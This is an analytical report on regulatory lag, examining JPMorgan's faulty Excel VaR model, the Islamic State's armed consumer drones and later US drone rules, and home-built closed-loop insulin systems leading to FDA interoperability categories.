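JPMorgan's internal task force later examined a new VaR model that the office had commissioned for this portfolio. According to its report, quoted in *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013), the model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. A macro could have done the copying more safely, so in this respect the bank had too little automation. The spreadsheets were risky because people were free to build a complicated model in an office program.

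The most damaging error was in how the model calculated relative changes in rates. It was supposed to divide the difference between the old and new rates by their average, but it "divided by their sum instead". If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the difference is 2 points and the average is 5%, so the correct relative change is 40%. Dividing by the sum, 10%, gives 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change it measured. In a simple model, that would also halve VaR, so a position with a true VaR of $150 million would show a VaR of $75 million, below a $100 million limit.

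A separate flaw also made the portfolio look less risky than it was. Some of the contracts rarely traded, and the model kept their prices the same from one day to the next, so they seemed to carry no risk. It should have estimated their prices from similar contracts that traded more often.

The bank's Model Review Group examined the model before use, noticed the manual copying and stale prices, and approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process and correct the pricing flaw. After the losses, the group found that nobody had automated the process, along with several further errors, including the faulty division. The spreadsheets did not choose the trades, and better ones might not have prevented the loss, but they weakened a measurement that managers were supposed to use to see when traders were taking too much risk.

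Kwak thinks this case is typical. He argues that anyone can build an important spreadsheet, and that someone can type over a formula without leaving a trace. He overstates the difficulty of checking, since Excel has tools that show which cells feed a formula, but somebody has to use them. His argument about incentives is stronger. If an error had doubled VaR, the traders would have hit their limit and demanded an investigation, but an error that halves it lets them trade more, so they have no reason to complain. Even if mistakes in both directions were equally common at first, the ones left uncorrected would tend to understate risk.

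### When a spreadsheet counts as a model

American law already applied to some spreadsheets in 2012. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, which can include a spreadsheet used to prepare the accounts. This duty depends on how the spreadsheet is used, so it applies whether a programmer or a trainee built it. A spreadsheet that only informs trading decisions may fall outside the duty.

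Bank supervisors had also issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. The April 2011 version defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates (quoted in Protiviti, 2026). That plainly included the spreadsheets JPMorgan's office began using nine months later. The bank had a review group of the kind supervisors wanted, but the group's conditions were not met.

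The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026, after fifteen years. They also rescinded related documents on credit scoring and on models used against money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the term "model" to complex methods. It excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets" and software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

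The exclusion depends on the calculation, so a VaR model built in Excel would still count. But the boundary may be hard to apply inside a large workbook. JPMorgan's error was simple arithmetic in a formula that fed a statistical model, and a bank that looked at that sheet alone could have decided it needed no review. Errors in simple sheets can also be expensive when no model is involved. *Breaking out of the cells* describes how an employee of Norway's sovereign wealth fund typed "December 1" instead of "November 1" in an Excel file in February 2023. The mistake led the fund to miscalculate its benchmark index and cost about $92 million.

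The new guidance also has limited force. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. One argument for this lighter approach is that listing and testing every small calculation would take staff away from the models that could do real damage. The guidance advises banks to consider how models interact, including the chance that several of them depend on the same faulty data or assumption.

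Generative AI and AI agents are also outside its scope, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. Banks decide for themselves what controls these tools need. That includes an agent that writes spreadsheet formulas, even if the finished workbook is complex enough to count as a model.

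## Fitting weapons and other payloads to consumer drones

An add-on to a consumer drone can kill someone directly, unlike a malicious macro. Consumer drones went on sale as flying cameras, and American regulators treated them as an aviation matter, with rules on where people could fly them, who could fly them and which ones owners had to register. In 2016 the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, killed two soldiers with a bomb hidden in a small drone. Within months it was bombing troops from the air with modified consumer drones.

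### A flying camera with lift to spare

A typical consumer drone has four propellers and would tip over almost at once if nothing corrected it. A human pilot cannot react fast enough to keep it level, so a small computer called an autopilot does this. The autopilot reads motion sensors hundreds of times a second, and if one side starts to drop, it speeds up the propellers on that side. A GPS receiver lets the drone hold its position in a breeze without input from the pilot.

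Smartphone manufacturers bought motion sensors, GPS chips and small cameras in such large numbers that the parts became cheap enough for consumer drones. Lithium batteries became light enough to keep a drone in the air for twenty minutes or more, and hobbyists wrote autopilot software and gave it away. By the mid-2010s, a beginner could unpack a drone and film a steady video the same afternoon.

A drone's autopilot corrects a tilt the same way whether the cause is a gust, a worn propeller or an extra load. Software written to handle wind can therefore also handle many payloads its designers never considered. The motors can also lift some extra weight, because a drone needs more thrust to climb and brake than to hover.

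Using this margin to carry something shortens the flight. In theory, the power needed to hover is proportional to weight<sup>1.5</sup>. A drone that becomes 20% heavier needs about 1.31 times the power, so a battery that lasted 28 minutes lasts about 21. Many people accept the shorter flight to carry a better camera, a water sampler or a packet of medicine, and smugglers accept it to drop drugs and telephones into prisons. A manufacturer could prevent heavy loads by fitting weaker motors, but the drone would then fly badly in wind for everybody.

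### The Islamic State's drones

Islamic State became interested in drones in 2013, according to Peter Layton's article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In August 2014 a video appeared of a drone's reconnaissance flight over a Syrian air base near Raqqa. The group's fighters later captured the base, using approaches that the drone had filmed. In the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, operators likewise needed only a drone with a camera to watch the streets and direct suicide drivers around roadblocks.

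A bomb on an Islamic State drone first killed people in October 2016. *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* (Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova, 2017) recounts that Kurdish forces brought down a drone and took it to their base to inspect, where a hidden bomb killed two soldiers. The researchers thought this trick would work only occasionally, but by January 2017 the group had released a video of its drones dropping small bombs.

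*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gives the most detailed account of the campaign. At the campaign's peak in spring 2017, the Islamic State carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, described a day when 70 drones flew and a moment when 12 armed drones were overhead at once. He said the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. American jets controlled the sky above, but troops on the ground could only shoot at the drones with small arms.

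The scale of the campaign owed more to organisation than to the modifications, which were simple and cheap. In Mosul, Iraqi forces found standard forms, some filled in during 2015, with pre-flight checklists and a box to tick for "bombing". The group had evidently been planning such attacks for a year or more.

The bombs killed few people. Military officials put the total at more than a dozen. If that is roughly right, most attacks killed nobody, since even 60 attacks a month would make 180 in three months. Injuries are harder to count. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten people a day wounded by drones, or nearly 300 a month, while Rassler writes only of dozens. These figures exclude people killed by the car bombs and mortars that drones helped to aim, who may have been more numerous.

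The attacks had a much greater effect on how people fought and lived. Residents of Mosul checked the sky before leaving home, and Layton thinks the constant harassment lowered soldiers' morale and slowed the recapture of the city. The Pentagon began a $700 million crash programme against small drones. According to the group's files, it spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the American programme was also meant to deal with better-armed opponents.

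### Buying from ordinary shops

Rassler traced purchases to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. American court records list nine of them, in the United States and Canada, which sold drone parts, rocket parts and counter-surveillance equipment in 2014 and 2015 to a network run by two Bangladeshi brothers. Investigators believe the group wanted these items mainly to defend itself against American drones. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons recovered in war zones, followed nine captured drones back to the other seven companies, retailers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. No company appears in both sets of evidence, so the group probably had other unidentified suppliers.

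The brothers' early purchases appear to have been legal, though some should have looked strange. On 24 March 2015, one of them ordered $1,376.09 worth of drone parts, then repeated the order eleven times the same day. The parts were going to Sanliurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State controlled. No rule required regulators to act when someone placed a dozen identical orders for delivery near a war zone. The few obstacles were ordinary commercial or customs checks. One company cancelled an order because it had to ship to the address on the buyer's PayPal account, and Turkish officials detained a shipment of rocket flight computers and sent it back.

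Rassler suggests automated screening of such orders, like the checks banks run for money laundering. This could have exposed the brothers earlier, but it would also flag journalists and aid workers, who have good reasons to order drones near a war, so somebody would have to review the alerts.

In December 2015 an American strike killed one brother in Syria, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested some of the network's members. The bombing campaign still peaked about sixteen months later. The surviving brother had set up new companies in Spain and Bangladesh, and there were probably other buyers too.

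Observers reported only seven sightings of the group's drones in September 2017. A drone can be seen without dropping anything, so bombings had probably fallen at least as steeply, provided that people were still reporting what they saw. That summer the Iraqi army finished recapturing Mosul. American aircraft also destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who obtained, armed or distributed the drones. Arrests of more suppliers in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark came on 22 and 23 September, too late to explain most of the drop. The loss of territory was probably decisive, because the group had relied on captured factories and explosives to arm so many drones.

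### What American law covered in those years

While this was happening, American regulators were mainly trying to keep drones from hitting aircraft or falling on people.

| Date | Measure | Regulatory trigger | Time from the October 2016 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Congress exempts hobby flying from new FAA rules | Purpose of the flight | 4 years 8 months before |
| December 2015 | FAA requires hobbyists to register drones | Weight | 10 months before |
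| August 2016 | FAA's commercial rule takes effect | Purpose of the flight | 2 months before |
| May 2017 | Court strikes down hobby registration | None | 7 months after |
| December 2017 | Congress restores registration | Weight | 14 months after |
| October 2018 | Congress bans armed drones | Weapon on board | 2 years after |
| October 2018 | Congress gives the Justice and Homeland Security Departments counter-drone powers | Threat to a protected site | 2 years after |
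| September 2023 | Owners must comply with Remote ID | Flight of a registrable drone | 6 years 11 months after |

The 2012 exemption suited model aircraft, which hobbyists often built themselves and flew at club fields, but it also covered ready-made quadcopters flown by people with no ties to a club. It allowed the FAA to act against a hobbyist who endangered other aircraft, but not to write new rules for hobby flying. When the FAA told hobbyists to register anyway, a model aircraft enthusiast named John Taylor sued. In the same spring that the Islamic State's drone bombing peaked, a federal appeals court agreed with him that the agency had made the kind of rule Congress had forbidden.

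The 2016 commercial rule required pilots to pass a knowledge test, use a drone weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms), and normally keep it in sight and below 400 feet. It also barred them from carrying hazardous material or dropping anything in a way that put people or property at undue risk. But the rule was meant for businesses that wanted to obey the law, and it did not cover hobby flights.

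In October 2018 Congress repealed the hobby exemption and prohibited anyone from flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission. The ban came two years after the first deaths, or 34 months after a similar attempt that Kurdish forces say they encountered in December 2015. Congress was early by one measure, since Rassler had noted in July that the Islamic State and its followers had not yet used a drone as a weapon in the West. The ban carries a fine of up to $25,000, which is more likely to deter a hobbyist who wants to film a drone carrying a gun than someone prepared to bomb a crowd, who already faces far harsher penalties.

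Under Remote ID, a drone in flight broadcasts a radio signal containing an identifier, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal. The FAA published the rule in January 2021 and began full enforcement in March 2024.

### Flight limits set by the manufacturer

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, began restricting flights before most of these laws existed. In 2013 it introduced geofencing, which keeps drones out of no-fly zones. Fortune (2015) explained that the drone compares its GPS position with a map of these zones, warns the pilot near a boundary and does not cross it. A mandatory update in December 2015 was to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during matches.

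DJI could use geofencing to restrict drones it had already sold by sending them a new map, which no government could do. By April 2017 it had marked large parts of Iraq and Syria as no-fly zones. In May it announced that owners would have to activate their drones online, which would load the restrictions for the country where they were flying. Without activation, a drone would lose its live video and could fly no more than 50 metres from the pilot, compared with a Phantom 4's normal control range of more than 4.8 kilometres.

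Rassler cites reports that the Islamic State got around DJI's no-fly zones by altering the drones' software or interfering with their satellite reception, though he could not tell whether these methods worked. DJI's limits did not apply to the drones that the group assembled itself. A buyer could also activate a drone in one country and send it to another, or hide where it was activated. One drone found in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar had come from an Indian website in August 2016, and its activation record pointed to the United Kingdom. The no-fly zones could also obstruct Iraqi forces, who had begun using armed consumer drones too.

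Geofencing was better suited to stopping pilots who did not know or care that they were near an airport. They had no reason to modify their drones, and the limit required no effort from them, like Microsoft's later block on macros in files from the internet.

DJI nevertheless removed most of this protection in the United States on 13 January 2025, after similar changes in Europe. Its app would still warn pilots near airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires but would no longer stop them, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted*. DJI (2025) said geofencing had been a voluntary feature from a time when formal rules were sparse. It said regulators now published their own maps and held the operator responsible for each flight, and Remote ID made enforcement easier.

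This explanation is reasonable, though incomplete. The old system also inconvenienced pilots with official permission to fly in a restricted area, who still had to get DJI to unlock it. But Remote ID helps the police find a pilot after a flight has begun, while a geofence could stop the drone from entering the area. No American law had required DJI to provide geofencing, so the company was free to remove it.

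By the tenth day of the football World Cup in June 2026, US federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement Can Take* (2026). Many of the pilots were probably careless or just wanted a view of the stadium. The count does not show how many of them the old no-fly zones would have stopped.

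### Ukraine and the move from products to parts

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have used armed small drones on a far larger scale than the Islamic State did. At first, volunteers bought consumer models and sent them to the front. DJI suspended sales to both countries in April 2022, but people could still buy its drones elsewhere and bring them in. Ukrainian workshops also began assembling their own from the kinds of motors, cameras and flight controllers hobbyists use in racing drones. By 2024, Ukraine was producing more than a million small drones a year.

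Mass production weakens any control that depends on a finished consumer product. A manufacturer's geofence does not apply to a drone that someone else assembled, and a government trying to restrict the parts would have to deal with many suppliers of cheap components that also have civilian uses. Mass production also makes the term "add-on" less exact, because a workshop that builds a drone to carry explosives is making a weapon from the start.

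Add-ons remain important for countering jammers, which cut the radio link between pilot and drone. One such add-on is a guidance module, a small computer that uses the drone's camera to keep it heading towards a target the pilot has selected, even if the link fails. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 such kits. Because the module overcomes a defence that worked well against unmodified drones, a unit that bought jammers may have to buy something else to protect itself.

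In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in an operation called Spiderweb. According to a former American army officer quoted in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), Ukraine moved more than 100 drones into Russia on trucks and launched them near their targets. The trucks allowed small drones, which have a short range, to reach bases far from the front.

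Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Newsweek that small armed drones posed a far greater threat than they had a few years earlier. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but Ukraine's experience supports his claim. Much of the American alarm in 2026, however, came from the war with Iran and its Shahed drones. Iran builds these as one-way attack weapons, so rules for consumer drones would have little effect on them.

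### Permission to stop a drone

Until 2018, American police officers who saw a dangerous drone had few lawful ways to stop it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions to Counter Unmanned* (2026), intercepting the drone's signals could violate wiretap law, jamming them could violate communications law, and shooting the drone down could count as destroying an aircraft. Taking control of it electronically might also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress had passed with human intruders in mind.

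The 2018 law exempted the Justice and Homeland Security Departments from some of these statutes when they protected certain sites and assets. Local police did not get a similar exemption until the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025, more than nine years after the deaths in Iraq. An interim rule in July 2026 set the conditions. Officers can qualify to detect and track drones through an online course, but they need two weeks of residential training, or a shorter course for prison staff, before they may disable or seize one. They may act only against a credible threat and in proportion to it, using approved equipment. They must also notify the FAA within five minutes of activating a system meant to disable drones.

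These precautions slow the spread of the new powers, but there are good reasons for them. Jamming can disrupt other users of the same frequencies, and a disabled drone may fall on the people the police are trying to protect. The larger difficulty is that few officers have been trained. By 1 July 2026, the day the rule took effect, the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. The figure will have grown since then, but *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reported that 29 governors were still asking for more training in October. In November the Department of Transportation announced a common process for federal agencies to test and deploy counter-drone equipment.

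### Restricting imports by country and capability

In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it, stopped approving new foreign-made drones and critical components, including motors, batteries and flight controllers. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces the security finding behind the decision. Government agencies warned of attacks, surveillance and stolen data, and wanted an American industry that could supply the country in wartime. Already approved models could stay on sale, and the government later exempted toys and, until January 2027, some other products.

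In July 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed going further by prohibiting the import and sale of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved. The proposed definition covers any drone that weighs 55 pounds or more, sprays pesticides, carries a thermal camera or laser scanner, incorporates military equipment or flies in a coordinated swarm, as drones in light shows do. The definition also covers docking stations, where drones land and recharge. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* notes that the responsible bureau had never before proposed restrictions based on capability instead of country or manufacturer.

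The proposal exempts American-made drones with the same capabilities as the foreign ones it restricts, and it considers only what a drone can do when it leaves the factory. These limits weaken a capability-based rule, which otherwise sounds better than one based on nationality because people can modify drones after purchase. The small camera quadcopters that the Islamic State turned into bombers would not have met any of the tests, although the FCC had opened a separate proceeding on other foreign drones already on sale a few days before the proposal. Meanwhile, a farmer who sprays crops or a sheriff who searches for missing people with a thermal camera could no longer buy a foreign model. According to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*, almost everyone who commented objected. People who stand to lose something are the most likely to comment,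 so this percentage is a poor guide to public opinion, but the comments do show who expected the ban to hurt them.

Neither measure would ground drones that people already own. Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, and an attacker could use one of those or buy an American model.

### Attackers and lawful owners

Registration, pilot tests and Remote ID all depend on the owner's cooperation, which someone planning an attack can refuse. Supporters of Remote ID reasonably argue that it still helps against attackers, because if nearly every lawful drone over a stadium identifies itself, the police can concentrate on any that do not. This requires receivers and equipment that can detect drones that are not broadcasting.

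Events in New Jersey in late 2024 suggest that Remote ID, the radio broadcast that identifies drones, was still of limited value. The requirement was fully in force when residents reported mysterious objects in the night sky. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads. Federal agencies eventually concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. Remote ID could not have identified the stars, but the episode shows that officials were still far from being able to pick out a hostile aircraft quickly.

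Supply controls affected the Islamic State unevenly. They worked poorly for drones, which hundreds of shops sold and the group could replace. Most governments restricted explosives long before consumer drones existed, and those restrictions apply however an attacker plans to deliver a bomb. In Mosul, the group had captured explosives and factories, so the restrictions no longer mattered there. In a country at peace, explosives are probably harder to get than drones, which may be one reason drone bombings have been common in wars and rare elsewhere. The Justice Department said the FBI had arrested five men accused of planning to use explosive-laden drones near a martial arts event at the White House in June 2026. It released no supporting details with the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how the alleged plot was discovered.

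Defences around a target can work against a drone regardless of who made it or whether its owner registered it. So can strikes on workshops and pilots, but only an army at war can use those. A jammer may still fail against a drone with a guidance module, and Rassler points out that each defensive system protects only the area around it, so an attacker can look for a place that has none. In the July 2026 rule, American officials acknowledged that federal counter-drone teams were too few for the scale of the threat.

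## Joining approved medical devices into an unapproved automatic system

In 2013, patients began connecting insulin pumps to glucose sensors at home because they wanted a treatment that no company yet sold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found a way to authorise systems much like theirs. It set requirements for each component and for how it connects to the others, so that the agency did not have to review every combination from scratch.

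### Closing the loop

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas produces little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Without enough insulin, glucose rises and acids can build up in the blood, a dangerous condition called ketoacidosis. Too much insulin can push glucose so low that the patient passes out or dies. Patients therefore have to work out doses many times a day, sometimes in the middle of the night.

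A continuous glucose monitor has a small sensor under the skin and sends out a reading every few minutes. An insulin pump delivers a steady background dose through a thin tube, and an extra dose when the patient eats. Someone still has to read the monitor, decide on a dose and adjust the pump. A control program can do much of this by using each new reading to predict where glucose is heading and change the pump's background rate. Engineers call this a closed loop because each dose affects later readings, which influence the next dose.

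Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), her target is 110, and her background rate is 1 unit an hour. The program predicts that her glucose will reach 210, which is 100 too high, so she needs 100/50 = 2 extra units. To deliver them over half an hour, the program raises the pump's rate to 5 units an hour. Five minutes later, when only a third of a unit of the extra insulin has gone in, a new reading arrives. If glucose is rising more slowly than expected, the program lowers the rate. It can also stop the pump, but it cannot remove insulin that is already in the body, so a falsely high reading is more dangerous than a falsely low one.

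Real programs use more information. According to Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, a home-built system called Loop considers the insulin already delivered, the carbohydrates the user has entered, the recent trend in glucose and the errors in its own earlier predictions. Users normally still have to announce their meals, as they do with commercial systems, although Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, have tested an open-source system without that step. (Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change.)

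### Why patients did not wait

The first home-made tools only moved data. Manufacturers locked readings into their own displays, so patients and their families wrote a program called Nightscout that sent the readings to the internet, where a parent could check a child's glucose from another building. *Transformations in Diabetes Care* (O'Donnell and Quigley, 2026) traces the next step to 2013, when Dana Lewis and her partner Scott Leibrand worked with others to let a program set the insulin dose. They gave the code away. The website for their system, OpenAPS, opened in February 2015 with instructions and reference designs, according to proto.life's *Medicine ignored this insulin problem. Hackers solved it* (2018). Loop, which runs on an iPhone, appeared the same year.

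Builders needed a pump that could be controlled by another device. Loop at first worked only with certain Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands, and it needed a small radio device to translate between the phone and the pump. The same security weakness could in principle have let a stranger control a patient's pump.

The builders adopted the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting, which *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* attributes to frustration with slow product development and delayed regulatory approval. O'Donnell and Quigley report that a commercial system can take more than eight years and tens of millions of dollars to reach the market, partly because the companies and universities involved must agree on rights, quality controls and responsibilities. Lewis had been using her own system for more than two years when Medtronic began selling its first, the MiniMed 670G.

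The monitor and the pump were the base technology, and the program and its radio link were the add-on. The FDA had generally approved the individual devices, but nobody had tested or cleared them for use together, as the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) explained. A company selling such a system would have needed the agency's permission. But each OpenAPS user built a system for personal use, which is why neither the FDA nor any other authority regulated it, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*.

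Nobody knows exactly how many people have built one. OpenAPS had counted 3,262 self-reported users of various home-built systems by March 2024. Lum and colleagues cite orders for Loop's radio device suggesting that up to 9,000 people were using Loop alone by early 2020.

### What the trials found

Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In 2018 Lewis presented data from 20 OpenAPS users, covering four to six weeks before and after they switched. *OpenAPS user glycemic data reported* (McDermid, 2018) reports that their average time in range rose from 75.8% to 82.2%, or about an hour and a half more a day. Time below 50 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, fell from 1.9% to 1.1%. All but two users improved.

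This was encouraging but weak evidence. Lewis was evaluating her own invention without a comparison group, and the participants, whom she described as highly motivated, had used pumps for almost 16 years on average.

Lum and colleagues followed a much larger group, 558 Americans aged 1 to 71 who had just started using Loop. Over six months their time in range averaged 73%, up from 67%. Severe low-glucose episodes, in which the patient needed someone else's help, seemed to fall by about 90%, from 181 to 18.7 per 100 person-years. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the earlier one came from participants' memories of the previous three months, whereas the researchers reviewed each later episode and counted it only if the description met their definition. Some people may also have started Loop just after a bad spell, which would have raised the earlier rate. The sample was also unusually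 wealthy, with 70% of those who gave their income living in households that earned at least $100,000 a year.

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the CREATE trial in New Zealand, which added a comparison group. The trial randomly assigned 48 children and 49 adults either to an open-source system (44 people) or to a pump and monitor that did not adjust doses automatically (53 people). The open-source system combined a version of the Android app AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. Children and adults benefited about equally.

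Neither group had a case of severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, though two people left the open-source group because of connection problems. The trial was too small to show that either complication is rare. When no events occur in a study, dividing three by the total observation time gives an approximate upper limit for the true rate. Following 44 people for 24 weeks gives about 20 person-years, so the true rate of severe lows could have been as high as 15 per 100 person-years, not far below the rate Lum and colleagues found. 2 Minute Medicine's *Open-source automated insulin delivery is effective in management of type 1 diabetes* also notes that the patients already had fairly good control and that few were poor. Everyone in the open-source group used the same make of pump and monitor, so the trial provides little evidence about the mixture of equipment that people assemble at home.

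The benefit was similar to that of a commercial product. ACP (2019), from the American College of Physicians, summarised a six-month trial with 168 patients in which a commercial closed loop also raised time in range from 61% to 71%, an adjusted advantage of 11 points over the control group. The two trials enrolled different people, so the three-point gap does not mean that the home-built system was better. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* lists a British comparison of 30 home-system users with 38 users of the 670G. It favoured the home-built systems by 78.5% to 68.2%, but the patients had chosen their own systems.

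The systems were not easy to prescribe, despite good results. According to a commentary quoted in ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023), doctors had to be willing to learn from their own patients because the systems lacked FDA approval.

### The overdose

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices after a report that one person had received an insulin overdose and needed medical attention. *FDA Safety Communication* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2019) reports that the patient's sensor was authorised, but an unauthorised program converted its signal into glucose values and sent them to an unauthorised dosing system. That system received repeated falsely high values and kept delivering insulin. The agency could not tell whether the values were wrong when they were sent or the dosing software had misread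 them.

If the patient in the earlier example really has a glucose of 100 mg/dL but the program receives a reading of 300, it calculates a dose of (300 − 110)/50 = 3.8 units of insulin. That is enough to lower glucose by 190 mg/dL in someone who has only 100. Sensible programs limit each dose, but that may not help if the false readings continue.

A single report cannot show how often such accidents happen, and people who use unauthorised systems may be reluctant to report them. Ordinary treatment is also dangerous. In the study by Lum and colleagues, 18% of participants said they had at least one severe episode of low blood sugar in the three months before they started Loop. MedTech Dive reported that the diabetes charity JDRF responded to the warning by saying each person should weigh the risks and benefits.

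Home builders had safeguards that depended on volunteers. Anyone could inspect the code, and experienced users reviewed changes. O'Donnell and Quigley describe how about 50 people left a popular system called iAPS and started a rival version, Trio, because they thought the iAPS lead developer was releasing updates without enough testing.

### Approving each part by its interface

By the time of the warning, the FDA had already made much progress toward a legal alternative. Under American law, a new type of medical device automatically goes into class III, the strictest category, regardless of its risk, and needs full premarket approval. If a company asks and the evidence is good enough, the agency can instead create a class II category with special requirements. Other companies can then use a quicker procedure by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the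 market. The FDA created three such categories in 21 months.

| Component | Category created | First product | Main duties concerning connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose monitor | March 2018 | Dexcom G6 | Accurate readings, secure transmission, no significant gaps in the data |
| Pump | February 2019 | Tandem t:slim X2 | Verified pairing, safe response to bad commands or lost contact, a log of doses and commands |
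| Controller | December 2019 | Tandem Control-IQ | Set standards for connected devices, safe response to bad data or lost contact, a log of commands and faults |

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets requirements for monitors, some of them numerical. A maker must compare readings with laboratory blood tests and show with 95% confidence that, for readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, more than 70% are within 15% of the laboratory value and more than 99% are within 40%. When the monitor shows more than 180, no laboratory value in the study may be below 70. The last rule addresses the most dangerous error for an automatic system, a high reading in someone whose glucose is already low.

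The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers what happens when the pump receives a nonsensical command or none at all. In the earlier example, the program had raised the rate to 5 units an hour. If the phone then lost contact with the pump for seven hours overnight and the rate stayed the same, the patient would get 28 extra units when she needed two. The maker must show that therapy remains safe after such a failure, for example by having the pump return to a programmed rate. The pump must also record every dose, command and malfunction, which would help investigators with questions like the one they could not answer in 2019.

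The FDA requires the most evidence from makers of controllers. Under its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), they need clinical data from the kinds of patient who will use the product and a study showing that those patients can operate it safely. They must specify how well a connected monitor and pump have to perform and how they will ensure that each one does. They also need a training plan and an agreement with the other manufacturers on who investigates complaints and injuries. The controller may take readings only from a monitor in the new category and send commands only to a pump in the new category, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. Its label must list the exact configurations patients can use.

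Five monitors, five pumps and five controllers could make 125 complete systems. Under the new scheme, the FDA reviews the 15 components instead of every combination, and manufacturers check the 25 connections between monitors and controllers and the 25 between controllers and pumps. The rules also go further than telephone terminal registration, which protected the network but not the equipment at the other end of the line.

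The regulatory lag was between four and five years if measured to the creation of the monitor category, and about six if measured to the controller category, the last of the set. The 2019 warning does not count as an endpoint because it was not binding on anyone. The new categories did not bind home builders either, but they gave companies a faster way to sell similar systems.

O'Donnell and Quigley give patients much of the credit for this change and for the arrival of commercial systems. O'Donnell belongs to the movement, and the claim is hard to test. If a commercial system takes eight years, Medtronic had probably started on the 670G before Lewis connected her pump. Two companies, Dexcom and Tandem, applied for the three new categories. Pressure from patients may still have shortened the wait.

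### From patients' code to a cleared product

The clearest link between the home builders and the new rules is Tidepool Loop. Tidepool, a non-profit, announced in 2018 that it would seek clearance for a version of Loop. According to Stanford Health Care, Tidepool applied at the end of 2020 and the FDA cleared the app on 23 January 2023. The app is available on prescription for people aged six and over, according to ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023). Brusco (2023) reported that Tidepool's chief executive, Howard Look, thanked the home builders and the participants in the Loop study. Lum and colleagues, some of whom worked at Tidepool, conducted that study.

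The FDA also cleared Tidepool's plan for adding other devices. MDedge's *FDA okays Tidepool Loop app to help guide insulin delivery* quotes the agency as saying the app could work with any interoperable device that met preset criteria. T1D Exchange explained that Tidepool would not have to apply again for each new monitor or pump if it followed the agreed steps.

However, patients could not use the app when the FDA cleared it, because no compatible pump was on the market. Medtronic and Insulet, two pump makers that had worked with Tidepool, had dropped out, and MedTech Dive reported that existing interoperable pumps were cleared only for use with their own manufacturers' controllers. The FDA's rules make it easier for companies to connect their products but do not require them to work with competitors. A newer pump, the twiist, later became the first to use Tidepool's algorithm. The chief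 executive of the company behind it said this had saved the company from developing its own algorithm.

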